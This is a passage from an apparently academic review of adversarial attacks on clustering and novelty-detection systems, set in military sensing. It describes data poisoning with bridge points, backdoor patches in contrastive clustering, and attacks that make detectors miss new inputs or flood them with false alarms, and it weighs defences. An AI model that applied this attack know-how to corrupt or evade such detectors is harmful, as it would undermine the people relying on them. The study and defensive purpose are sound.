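where the bars mean squaring every entry, adding the squares and taking the square root. In the example, nine pairs of real vehicles that used to be apart end up together. Each pair appears twice in the table, so the distance is √18, or about 4.2. It is the same for the decoy at 4 under single linkage and the decoy at 100 under k-means.

In these terms, a poisoning attack is a search for up to *m* planted items that maximize the distance. Biggio and colleagues also require the planted items to lie within a fixed range, such as that of the real data, which would rule out the decoy at 100. This helps explain why they suggest that k-means might withstand poisoning better than single linkage. In the example, no single decoy between 0 and 8 makes k-means merge the two groups, so their suggestion holds there as long as the defender can reject extreme readings.

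The distance weights every pair equally, but some pairs may matter more to an enemy. An army that wants its air defense radars grouped with civilian weather radars needs to change how only a few pairs are grouped, so a successful attack would score as minor damage.

### What planted points did in experiments

Biggio and colleagues tested single linkage because security software often used it. Their best attacks repeatedly planted a point in the middle of a gap between groups. The researchers averaged the results over five runs on each of three data sets. The fourth column of the table gives the number of final groups that the most scattered original group ended up in, under the attack that made this number highest. The last column gives the same number for points planted at random.

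| Data | Real and planted items | Groups before and after | Spread, chosen points | Spread, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in two dimensions | 80 and 20 (20% planted) | 4, then about 7 to 14 | 3.85 | 1.15 |
| Malware, described by six features of its web traffic | 475 and 25 (5%) | About 9, then about 20 to 25 | 2.76 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s, described by 784 pixels | 990 and 10 (1%) | 3, then 100 | 34.0 | 1.00 |

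The bridges broke groups apart, whereas the decoy at 4 joined them, because the researchers let the algorithm choose a new cutoff after each planted point. A bridge halves the gap between two groups, so the algorithm has to lower the cutoff to keep them separate. The lower cutoff splits any group whose own members lie farther apart than that distance. In the example, the real vehicles within each group are only 1 apart, so a cutoff of 1.5 would stop the decoy from joining the groups without splitting any of them. The images of digits were much more thinly spread, and two planted images, 0.2 percent of the data, were enough to push the number of groups to 100, the maximum allowed.

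Hardly any of the fragments of the digit groups mixed one digit with another. An analyst who expected three groups and got 100 would know something was wrong but could not easily say what the groups were. This resembles the ambiguity-increasing deception described in the U.S. Army's manuals more than the misleading kind.

These figures are worst cases in that the simulated attacker had perfect knowledge and could see exactly where the gaps were. An attacker who placed points at random achieved nothing on the malware and the digits, because the algorithm put each point in a group of its own. A real enemy would fall somewhere between the two.

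Two other design choices make the attacks look weaker than they might be. The algorithm always used the cutoff that best preserved the original grouping, which no real defender could find without already knowing that grouping. The attack also added points one at a time without searching for the best combination, so stronger attacks with the same number of points may exist.

In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues moved to a more realistic setting by attacking Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by what they do when they run. They calibrated the cutoff on half of a collection of 3,131 programs and grouped the other half. Every planted item had to be a working malicious program, so they took real ones and only added actions to them.

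Planting about 30 programs, or 2 percent of the data, reduced 40 groups to 5. At 5 percent, only one group remained. As in the worked example, the bridges merged groups because the tool used a cutoff set in advance. The two studies suggest that a defender must choose between a fixed cutoff, which lets bridges merge groups, and an adjustable one, which lets bridges split them.

The same attack stalled on 657 newer programs from five families. The candidate bridges lay too far from the groups on either side and ended up alone. The difference in results between the two data sets remains unexplained. The researchers suggest that the newer set's smaller number of features left less room for manipulation, but it had only slightly fewer, 78 against 85. A more likely reason for the failure is that the features were all yes-or-no values, so a point midway between two programs did not always exist,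 but this was true of both data sets.

Even the stalled attack did a lot of damage. The distance reached 250 for a test set of about 329 programs. The researchers describe this as 250 changed pairs, but by their formula it would be about 31,000 of the 54,000 pairs.

### Hiding an item inside an existing group

An enemy may prefer to leave the groups alone and slip something into one of them. Biggio and colleagues call this obfuscation. The attacker chooses the grouping that the defender should see, then alters the attack items, each by no more than a set distance *d*ₘₐₓ, to bring the algorithm's result as close to it as possible. In their version, each attack item *a* moves in a straight line toward *b*, the nearest member of the group it is meant to join:

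*a*′ = *a* + *α*(*b* − *a*), where *α* is the smaller of 1 and *d*ₘₐₓ/‖*b* − *a*‖.

The item stops at *b* if the limit allows it to get that far, and otherwise stops on the way.

In their 2013 paper, they added 100 images of the digit 3 to a set of 0s, 1s and 6s, and altered the 3s to move them closer to the 6s. The algorithm kept the 3s separate until the limit on how far each image could be moved reached about 3 to 4, when it grouped them with the 6s. Each pixel ranged from 0 to 1, so a distance of 3 is equivalent to turning nine pixels from fully black to fully white, or to making smaller changes in many pixels. The altered images still looked much like 3s.

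Larger alterations worked less well. Beyond a limit of about 4, the algorithm separated some of the 3s again. At the smaller limit, some altered images lay between the two groups and acted as bridges for the others, and moving them farther broke the connection. Biggio and colleagues conclude that an attacker might need to alter only a few items, which would pull the unaltered ones along, but they did not test this. If they are right, a defender who inspects the hidden items one by one may find that most are unaltered.

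### Moving items that nobody has altered

*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) showed that an attacker can also do damage by altering a single existing item without making it look like an outlier. Other items, called "spill-over" samples, then change groups even though the attacker never touches them.

K-means places each group's center at the average of its members, so altering one item can change how others are grouped. Suppose a group has 11 members with an average of 0, and an attacker moves a member at 5, on the side facing a second group, to the second group's center. The second center stays where it was, but the first group's remaining ten members now average −0.5. The boundary, which lies halfway between the centers, moves 0.25 away from the second group, and any item in that strip joins the second group. In general, the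 first center moves by the altered item's original distance from it divided by the number of remaining members, so the effect is tiny in a large group.

The attack accordingly had little effect on k-means. Two of 140 wheat kernels and 5 of 400 recorded hand postures changed groups, including the altered item in each case. The attack had more effect on Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the total squared distance. Altering one image moved 24 of 363 handwritten 1s and 4s in one test and 21 of 354 handwritten 8s and 9s in another.

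The claim that the altered item arouses no suspicion is somewhat doubtful. In the test that moved 24 images, the altered image was more unusual than about 90 percent of the data. In the four tests of Ward's method, the more ordinary the altered image looked, the fewer images changed groups, down to 2 of 400. The tests used different images, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests the attacker has to accept less damage to hide the altered item better.

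Chhabra and colleagues did not assume that the attacker knows which algorithm the defender uses. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) does not assume this either. In that paper, an attack on artificial data moved 50 of 5,000 points into the neighboring group by shifting all of them by the same small amount. In both cases, however, the attacker had the data and could submit altered versions and see the resulting groups. An army rarely sees how its enemy's software has grouped its vehicles.

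### Attacks on deep clustering

Plain k-means and single linkage work poorly on raw photographs, so deep clustering uses a neural network to learn features that are easier to group. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* that such a model usually stops learning before deployment. An enemy can alter an input to the finished model, creating an adversarial example, or plant images in its training data.

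They tested the first approach with small changes to photographs. A standard score of how well the groups match the true categories fell by 83.9 percent for a leading model and by 67.9 percent for one built to resist such changes. Anomaly detection did not stop the attack. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) found that defenses designed for ordinary classifiers also work poorly when a system clusters on learned features. An ensemble of deliberately different models did much better on three image data sets. This matters for radar because Agnihotri and Kaur's pulse sorter also clusters on learned features.

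Planting images is closer to what an army could do over months of being photographed. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, attacked a popular method that makes two altered copies of each training image, for example by cropping it or changing its colors, and trains a network to give both copies similar features and the same group. A small patch that survives in both copies is easy to match, so the network learns to rely on it and gives images with the patch similar features, whatever else they show.

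Zhou and colleagues put patches on 5 percent of the training images in STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. The resulting model grouped ordinary images with 78.7 percent accuracy, slightly better than a model trained on clean data, so a defender who tested it only on ordinary images would have found nothing wrong. When the test images had patches, its accuracy fell to 9.3 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The model trained on clean data still reached 74.5 percent on patched images, so the drop came mainly from the poisoned training data.

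The damage depended heavily on the data. ImageNet-10 has ten categories that are easier to tell apart. When 5 percent of its images were planted, accuracy was still 86.8 percent on patched images, compared with 88.9 percent on ordinary ones. When 20 percent were planted, accuracy on patched images fell to 58.4 percent. Similar types of military vehicle, which gave Stein and colleagues' detector the most trouble, are probably more like the data whose categories are harder to tell apart.

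In these tests, the researchers gave each category its own patch during training and then swapped the patches. An attacker who does this must know the category of every planted image. That would be hard for someone tampering with pictures on the internet, but an army that marks its own vehicles knows what they are. When Zhou and colleagues patched only one category, the attack was weaker, and accuracy on patched images from other categories was 80.5 percent.

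They also tried to repair a poisoned model by retraining it on a screened tenth of the data under the guidance of a clean model. Accuracy on patched images rose from 73.3 to 85.8 percent, close to the 89.0 percent of a model that had never been poisoned. But this method requires a clean model, which the defender could use instead.

### From planted numbers to vehicles and transmissions

All these experiments used civilian data, and most of the attackers could change numbers or files with almost no effort. The 30 programs that ruined Malheur's groups, for example, were copies of existing ones. A military attacker would have to build and transport 30 decoy vehicles and supply crews to place them, and the defender's sensors would have to detect them.

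In a war, however, the enemy may control far more of the data than the 1 or 5 percent used in the experiments. While someone who sends malware to a shared collection adds to what thousands of others have sent, a program that groups an enemy's radars or vehicles gets nearly all its data from that enemy. The enemy can also change its real equipment and routines as well as plant false ones.

A planted object must also produce the right reading. Biggio and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, because the attack yields only the desired feature values and the attacker still has to make a real object that has them. Sensor error makes this harder because a bridge either merges the groups or has no effect. In the worked example, a decoy that measures anything between 3.5 and 4.5 merges the groups, but one that measures 3.4 does nothing. In *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning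 and A Case Study*, Zheng and Li (2025) saw similar behavior in another method, convex clustering, which withstood moderate disturbances and then changed abruptly as the disturbances grew.

If the enemy aims for 4 and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1, a single decoy lands in the window about 38 percent of the time. With three decoys, the chance that at least one lands there is about 76 percent. The chance of a merger is higher still, because two decoys that miss on opposite sides can together form a bridge. Sensor error therefore means the enemy needs more decoys to succeed reliably, but it does not prevent the attack.

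False transmissions are cheaper than false vehicles, so radar sorting is a more likely target. In *Deinterleaving RADAR emitters with optimal transport distances*, Mottier, Chardon and Pascal (2023) rejected k-means for this task because the number of radars is unknown, and used HDBSCAN instead. That algorithm is related to single linkage but treats points in sparse regions as farther apart than they are. One stray pulse is therefore unlikely to join two dense groups, and an enemy would need to plant several close together.

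Mottier and colleagues deliberately split radar pulses into too many groups, then merge the groups that were active at the same times. In one simulated signal with 8,917 pulses from three radars, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN found 11 groups by frequency and pulse width before the merging step. An enemy who coordinates when two radars transmit might be able to mislead the merging step, but the researchers did not simulate a deceptive transmitter.

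Agnihotri and Kaur added stray pulses to simulated signals, and their sorter still reached an F1 score of about 0.81 with 30 percent clutter. But the clutter was random, and random points also did little harm in the malware and digit experiments. The sorter's settings also allowed as few as three pulses to form a group, so it could mistake a short burst of similar false pulses for another radar.

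An enemy may not need a separate transmitter. *BladeSEI* (2026) notes that software-defined radars can change their settings from one pulse to the next, which can make one radar look like several. It describes a possible counter, which is to identify each transmitter by the small, unintended irregularities its hardware leaves in the signal. An operator can change frequency and pulse width with a command but has much less control over hardware flaws.

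Ship tracks are the military-relevant data most like the data in the malware experiments, because crews broadcast the information themselves. An attacking crew knows its own broadcasts and can collect other ships' public ones. Its main obstacle is not knowing which features a surveillance center computes or where the resulting groups lie. If the center groups each batch of tracks from scratch, a false track also stops affecting the groups once it leaves the batch, unless the center keeps retraining on the tracks it has collected.

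## Building an alarm for unfamiliar inputs and testing it under attack

A supervised classifier has to assign every object to one of the categories in its training data, even if the object fits none of them. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, use the term "closed-set assumption" for the assumption that a classifier will meet only the kinds of object it saw in training. A new enemy vehicle breaks this assumption. A novelty alarm can detect the vehicle, but the enemy can also attack the alarm.

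### Why a classifier can be confident about a vehicle it has never seen

Training teaches a classifier where one known category ends and the next begins, but not where the known categories end altogether. Suppose a classifier separates trucks from tanks by one feature, the brightness *b* of the radar echo. The trucks in its training data measure about 2 and the tanks about 6, so training puts the boundary at 4 and might arrive at

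P(tank) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − *b*)).

An ordinary tank at 6 gets an 88 percent probability of being a tank. A steel bridge at 20 gets more than 99.9999 percent, although nothing in the training data looked like it. This happens because the formula measures how far an object lies on the tank side of the boundary, and a strange object can lie very far past that boundary.

Classifiers with more categories usually convert their scores *s*ₖ into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

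*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 across the known categories, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Softmax also ignores the overall level of the scores and uses only the differences between them. If a familiar tank scores 12 for "tank", 8 for "truck" and 7 for "launcher", it gets a 97.6 percent probability of being a tank. An unfamiliar vehicle that scores only 5, 1 and 0 gets the same probability.

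### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest alarm uses the classifier's own confidence and sounds when the largest softmax probability is low. It would miss the new vehicle in the example. An alarm that uses the largest raw score would notice the drop from 12 to 5, and so would one that uses the energy, which combines all the scores:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ).

A higher energy means a less familiar input. The familiar tank has an energy of about −12 and the new vehicle about −5. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) points out that some categories get higher raw scores than others even when the evidence for them is no stronger. The energy therefore depends partly on which category the input resembles, and *TriScore* corrects for this by subtracting each category's average score.

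Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, cite a hypothesis by Dietterich and Guyer that confidence scores respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, a known tank half hidden by trees could set off the alarm, while a new vehicle with a familiar turret and tracks might not.

Another approach measures distance from the training examples. A neural network turns an image into a list of features *z* before it computes any category scores. The Mahalanobis distance compares that list with the average *μ*ₖ of each category:

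*D*(*z*) = minₖ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ).

The matrix *Σ* describes how much the features vary within categories and how they vary together. With a single feature, *D* is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest category average, so an input three standard deviations away scores 9. *D* can miss a new object because the network learned its features to tell known categories apart and may have discarded the information that distinguishes the new object from them. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) call such losses blind spots.

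Density estimation needs no category labels, so it also suits unsupervised systems. A program uses the training data to estimate *p*(*x*), the probability density at each input, and the alarm uses −log *p*(*x*), which is high for improbable inputs. This can fail badly when there are many features. Suppose there are 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every feature is exactly 0, and −log *p*(*x*) is about 500 lower there than for a typical training example. The alarm would treat this input as extremely familiar, although no training example is close to average in all 1,000 features. Jaziri and colleagues note that density can also rank images wrongly because it is sensitive to low-level statistics. Some alarms instead check whether an input's density is typical of the training data.

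The last common score is the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *r*(*x*)‖, where *r*(*x*) is the output of a program that has learned to rebuild familiar inputs from compressed or corrupted versions. Hage and colleagues used this idea for ship tracks. An unfamiliar input can still have a small total error if each feature is ordinary and only the relationships between features have changed. To catch such cases in tables of numbers, Jaziri and colleagues also checked whether the rebuilt features keep their original order, and their average AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.86.

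AUROC is the most common measure of a novelty alarm's performance. It is the probability that the alarm rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect alarm has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and an alarm with an AUROC of 0 rates every unfamiliar input as more familiar than every familiar one.

Another drawback of density and reconstruction error is that neither depends on the classifier. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) shifted artificial data by the same amount in different directions. A model's prediction error depended strongly on the direction, but the density score hardly changed. An alarm based on density could therefore sound all day because of fresh snow that does not affect the classifier's labels.

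### New objects and known objects in new conditions

Li and colleagues list three reasons why an input may look unfamiliar. It may show a kind of object that was absent from the training data, such as a kangaroo in front of a self-driving car trained on city streets. It may show a known object with an unusual modification, such as a vehicle with a large bullbar. Or it may show a known object in different light or weather. Researchers call the arrival of new kinds of object, such as a new missile launcher, semantic shift. They call changes in the appearance of known kinds, such as the painted Russian trucks, covariate shift.

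A defender should create a new category for the launcher and probably file an intelligence report on it, but should restore the truck's old label and perhaps add more varied training pictures.

Common alarms do not show which response is right. Jaziri and colleagues tested ten of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They used five kinds of unfamiliar image: butterflies, handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs that they had flipped, partly blacked out or turned into adversarial examples. The Mahalanobis distance separated familiar from unfamiliar images best, with an average AUROC of 0.84. When the researchers used the same score to sort the unfamiliar images into the five kinds, they got only about half right, compared with 20 percent for guessing if the kinds were equally common.

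On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.64 and sorted only 19 percent of the images correctly, so it gave almost no information about the kind of shift. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples and flipped photographs scored closer to familiar images than butterflies and digits did, so an analyst who checked the strangest inputs first would reach the manipulated ones last.

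The underlying problem is that an alarm reduces an image to one number, so it cannot distinguish a truck under a tarpaulin from a new launcher if both score 9. Jaziri and colleagues proved more generally that, for almost any single score, very different populations of inputs can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. The proof does not show that an enemy's vehicles would form such populations, but the experiments show that the problem is common in practice.

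Using several measurements helps. Jaziri and colleagues added noise to each image at several strengths, used a generative model to remove it, and compared the results by pixels, structure, texture and other properties. A small network trained on these comparisons sorted 71 percent of the CIFAR-10 images and 62 percent of the ImageNet images correctly. Combining all ten ordinary scores worked equally well on CIFAR-10 but reached only 34 percent on ImageNet. These figures are optimistic for military use because the network learned from labeled examples of every kind of shift, and a defender has no examples of disguises the enemy has not yet used. Without such labels, the new method sorted about half the images correctly on both sets.

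### Tests on radar images of vehicles

The standard public dataset for radar target recognition is MSTAR, a 1995 US collection of airborne radar images showing ten types of military vehicle. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from echoes collected along the aircraft's path. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) gives the dataset's size as 14,557 images.

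To test an alarm, researchers leave some vehicle types out of training and treat them as the enemy's new equipment. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR types: a self-propelled howitzer, an infantry fighting vehicle, a scout car and two armored personnel carriers. They then gave it 3,502 test images of all ten types, which added two tanks, a truck, a bulldozer and an anti-aircraft gun. The network's largest softmax probability separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well.

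Lee and Kim then swapped the two groups, training the network on the tanks, truck, bulldozer and gun and using the other five types as unknowns. Softmax confidence worked poorly as an alarm in this test because the scores of known and unknown vehicles overlapped much more. A badly placed threshold was not the cause, since the best threshold hardly moved.

There are 252 ways to choose five types out of ten, and a good result on one of them could be luck. A defender should therefore test an alarm on many choices of held-out vehicles and look at the worst results as well as the average. Lee and Kim also used the test images to find the best threshold, which somewhat inflated even the good result. In a war, the defender has to fix the threshold before the new vehicle appears.

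Radar images are also harder to work with than photographs. Lee and Kim point to their low resolution, the grainy noise called speckle, echoes from the surroundings, and the similarity of different vehicles' echoes. They propose subtracting the features of one image from those of another, which cancels whatever the two backgrounds have in common. The subtraction does not cancel random noise, and it should help less when the enemy's vehicles stand in terrain unlike that of the training images.

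MSTAR can also test the effect of new conditions. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes a standard test that trains a classifier on three vehicle types with the radar angled down at 17 degrees, then tests it on the same types at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Another test uses different versions of the BMP-2 fighting vehicle and the T-72 tank. The paper uses these tests for recognition, but they would also suit a novelty alarm. If an alarm flags a T-72 at 45 degrees as often as it flags an unfamiliar vehicle type, it is mostly detecting the change of angle.

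### Setting the threshold and choosing outlier examples

A defender usually has plenty of familiar data and few examples of what the enemy will do next. Kozyra and Reinert therefore set the threshold from familiar data alone. They score familiar examples held back from training and set the threshold so that only a small share *α* of those scores exceed it. If new familiar inputs resemble the held-back ones, the false-alarm rate will be close to *α*. Gursoy and Mansard recommend the same method for practical use, with *α* at 5 percent. A defender who watches 10,000 familiar tracks a day would then get about 500 false alarms a day.

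A lower false-alarm rate requires more data. With 1,000 held-back examples and a target of 1 percent, only ten examples lie above the threshold, and the true rate could easily be from about 0.5 to 1.7 percent. The uncertainty is greater if many of the examples show the same few vehicles. If the held-back images all come from summer, the rate also changes in other seasons.

This method controls false alarms but not missed detections, which depend on what the enemy fields. Lee and Kim warn that thresholds tuned on a few unknown targets become less accurate as more new types appear. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that thresholds on class confidence rely on the assumption that unknown inputs will get low probabilities. Adversarial images can violate this assumption by producing high confidence.

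Published tests often use another threshold, at which the alarm catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar test inputs, and report how many familiar inputs it then flags. This figure is useful for comparing alarms, but a defender cannot use it to predict the number of false alarms, because the tester needs the unfamiliar inputs to set the threshold.

Designers can also show the classifier unfamiliar examples during training, a method called outlier exposure. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, write its objective as

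*L* = average of CE(*f*(*x*), *y*) over known images + *λ* × average of KL(*f*(*x*′), *U*) over outliers.

The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct label *y* to a known image *x*. The second is small when the classifier spreads its confidence evenly over all the categories for an outlier *x*′. *U* stands for these equal probabilities, and the number *λ* sets how much the outliers count.

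The choice of outliers matters a great deal. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with outliers from TinyImageNet, another set of everyday photographs. It reached an AUROC of 0.9997 on TinyImageNet categories it had not seen, but only 0.906 on CIFAR-100, a set closely related to CIFAR-10. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argue that training with attacked outliers works only when those outliers closely resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier later receives, which they usually do not. For a vehicle classifier, pictures of other armies' vehicles would probably be much better outliers than pictures of flowers.

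Later methods look for more useful outliers or create them. *ATOM* (2020) selects the most informative examples from a large pool. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) generates fake outliers as lists of features rather than whole images. Either approach might help an army that has few pictures of unfamiliar equipment, though invented outliers may not resemble the enemy's next vehicle any better than collected ones do.

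### False familiarity and false novelty

Suppose an alarm gives each input *x* a score *g*(*x*) and sounds when the score is above a threshold *τ*. An attacker can add a small change *δ* to the input. In a false familiarity attack, the attacker starts with an unfamiliar input and looks for a *δ* that brings *g*(*x* + *δ*) down to *τ* or below. In a false novelty attack, the attacker starts with a familiar input and looks for a *δ* that raises *g*(*x* + *δ*) above *τ*.

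Enevoldsen and colleagues tested false familiarity and false novelty attacks on an alarm that uses the largest raw category score. They trained one network on 20 categories of TinyImageNet and held out the other 180 as unfamiliar. Without an attack, the AUROC was 0.83. The simulated attacker knew the network completely and knew which images were unfamiliar. A single-step false familiarity attack reduced the AUROC to 0.12, and one with many small steps reduced it to 0.01. The corresponding false novelty attacks reduced it to 0.34 and 0.06.

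Making an unfamiliar input look familiar was easier than the reverse because the attacker had to raise only one category's score. To make a familiar tank look new, an attacker has to lower its score for "tank" without raising its score for "truck" or any other category.

The results changed when the attacker did not know which images were unfamiliar and altered all the images in the same way. A false familiarity attack then barely lowered the AUROC, because familiar and unfamiliar images both became more familiar and kept roughly the same order. But it could push the median image above the familiarity of 99 percent of the original images. A deployed alarm has a fixed threshold, so it would not have gone off for at least half of the images, counting familiar and unfamiliar ones together. An army that covers all its vehicles, old and new, with one pattern would be attempting something similar.

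*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives another example of damage that AUROC understates. Under a stronger attack, AUROC fell by 6.72 percent, but the share of familiar images flagged when the alarm detected 95 percent of unfamiliar ones doubled. A defender should therefore also count missed detections and false alarms at the threshold the alarm will use.

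### Alarms against attacks on the classifier

An attacker may not know about the alarm and may try only to make the classifier mislabel an input. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 alarms would detect such attacks. They altered familiar photographs until standard networks mislabeled them, without trying to fool the alarms, and judged all 16 inadequate.

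The strongest results came from a network trained on ImageNet. After an attack altered the photographs in many small steps, 12 of the 16 alarms had an AUROC below 0.06, meaning they almost always scored the altered photographs as more familiar than the originals. This is probably because the attack raises a wrong category's score until the network is more confident than it is with ordinary photographs, and alarms based on confidence give more confident predictions a higher familiarity score.

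Only two alarms, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, partly worked. The original version had an AUROC of 0.9995 against the attack with many steps, and 0.90 when the attack altered only a square patch of the image. But it did about as well as guessing against two other attacks, with an AUROC of 0.53 against one that takes a single step and 0.49 against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. A defender who had tested the alarm only against the many-step attack would have missed these failures.

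Two years later, Gursoy and Mansard found only modest improvement. They compared 16 alarms, including their own, TriScore, on four networks and ten attacks, again without letting the attacker target the alarm. TriScore combines the energy with measures of how close the network is to changing its label and how much its output changes when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. It had the best average AUROC on every network, but those averages were only 0.62 to 0.72. To catch 95 percent of the attacked images, it would have had to flag 71 to 89 percent of the ordinary ones.

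TriScore did worse than seven of its rivals on unfamiliar images that nobody had attacked. The best of the seven averaged 0.87 on those images but lost more than 25 points under attack. An alarm chosen for its results on unattacked images may therefore be easy for an enemy to defeat.

Gursoy and Mansard also tested TriScore against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the alarm and designs images to get past it. TriScore was not robust to these attacks, and many of the images designed to fool it also got past several simpler alarms.

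### Attacks on the alarm itself

Azizmalayeri and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that alarms fail against informed attackers, by attacking the alarms' scores directly. They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and eight other image sets as the unfamiliar data, and changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255. The best alarm's AUROC fell from 0.995 without an attack to 0.000 when they altered both the familiar and the unfamiliar images.

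They also showed that attacking only the classifier can make an alarm look stronger than it is. One earlier defense kept an AUROC of 0.813 when they attacked its category labels, but only 0.544 when they attacked its alarm. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 alarms only against attacks on the classifier, so attackers who knew about the alarms could probably have done even better.

The main defense is adversarial training, in which designers attack the model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained their alarm on attacked familiar images, attacked outliers and outliers made by a generator. Under the double attack, the alarm's AUROC was 0.693.

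Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain why designers have to attack both familiar images and outliers during training. In a small two-dimensional example with two known categories and two regions of outliers, training against attacks on the known categories protected only those categories, and attackers could still make outliers look familiar. When training used attacks on the outliers instead, attackers could still make known examples look unfamiliar. ATOM, which trains only against attacks on outliers, showed the same pattern on photographs. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.50 against false familiarity but only 0.03 against false novelty.

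Their own method, HALO, trains against both attacks and tries to limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the same limit of 8 brightness steps. The first two rows average results over eight unfamiliar sets, while the others use only CIFAR-100, which is harder.

| Alarm | No attack | False novelty | False familiarity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
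| Mahalanobis distance, 2022 test | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues' defense, 2022 test | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| Plain outlier exposure, 2025 test | 0.906 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues' defense, 2025 test | 0.801 | 0.536 | 0.605 | 0.350 |
| HALO, 2025 test | 0.834 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.489 |

HALO is a real improvement on the 2022 defense in the same test, but under the double attack it was still no better than guessing on CIFAR-100. Across all six unfamiliar sets in the 2025 test, HALO's AUROC under the double attack averaged about 0.62. The 2022 defense scored 0.693 in its designers' test but only 0.350 in the later one, partly because CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10. Military vehicles also often look alike, so the harder test is probably the better guide.

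Other recent defenses have similar limits. *RODEO* (2025) generates outliers suited to the training data. In tests that treated one CIFAR-10 category at a time as normal, its average AUROC fell from 0.874 without an attack to 0.693 under a strong combination of attacks. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) scores several noisy copies of an input and uses the median score, which one small change cannot easily control. Adding more noise made it more robust but less accurate on ordinary inputs. HALO has a similar trade-off, since plain outlier exposure beats it by about 7 points on CIFAR-100 when there is no attack.

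All these attackers had complete knowledge of the system and could change every pixel. An army can repaint its vehicles, but it cannot choose the defender's background, viewing angle or sensor noise, and it rarely has a copy of the defender's model. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tried attacks designed on other models, and their alarm kept an AUROC between 0.865 and 0.928 even when the attacks altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. These were simple one-step attacks, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. Similarly, the pattern in the boat experiment worked less well against a detector that its designers had not used. Keeping the alarm's design secret and changing it often should therefore help, but a defender should not assume that the design will stay secret.

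### Flooding the alarm with odd objects

An enemy who knows nothing about the model can still trigger false alarms by putting strange objects in view. Suppose a defender watches 10,000 tracks a day, of which 20 belong to new enemy equipment. The alarm detects 90 percent of the new equipment and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of everything else. It correctly flags 18 tracks and wrongly flags about 100, so analysts have about 118 alarms to check, of which 15 percent are real. Most of these alarms are false even without enemy interference, because new equipment is so rare.

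The enemy now adds 300 odd-looking objects a day, and the alarm flags 80 percent of them. These 240 extra alarms bring the daily total to about 358, of which only 18, or 5 percent, are new equipment. If each check takes five minutes, the daily work rises from about 10 hours to 30. A team that can still check only 118 alarms, chosen at random, will find about 6 of the 18.

Standard improvements to the alarm help little. Halving its false alarms on ordinary tracks would raise the share of alarms that are real from 5.0 to 5.8 percent, and detecting all the new equipment would instead raise it to 5.6 percent. Raising the threshold could lower that share if the planted objects look stranger than the new equipment, because the real alarms would disappear first.

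Grouping the alarms is more promising. If the 300 objects come in only six designs, analysts could check one of each and set the rest aside, which would bring the number of checks back to about 124. The enemy can respond by making every object different, which costs more, or by giving the new equipment the same odd covering as the planted objects. In the second case, analysts who set a whole group aside would discard the new equipment along with the planted objects.

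## Deciding whether a flagged input is new or manipulated

A novelty alarm can give the same score to a new launcher, an old truck under new paint and a decoy, so the defender has to work out which one it flagged before deciding what to do.

### Weighing two explanations

Bayes' rule combines what the defender believed beforehand with what the sensors recorded. Let *M* mean that the enemy manipulated the input, *N* that the input is unfamiliar but unmanipulated, and *x* what the sensors recorded. Then

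P(*M* | *x*) / P(*N* | *x*) = [P(*M*) / P(*N*)] × [P(*x* | *M*) / P(*x* | *N*)].

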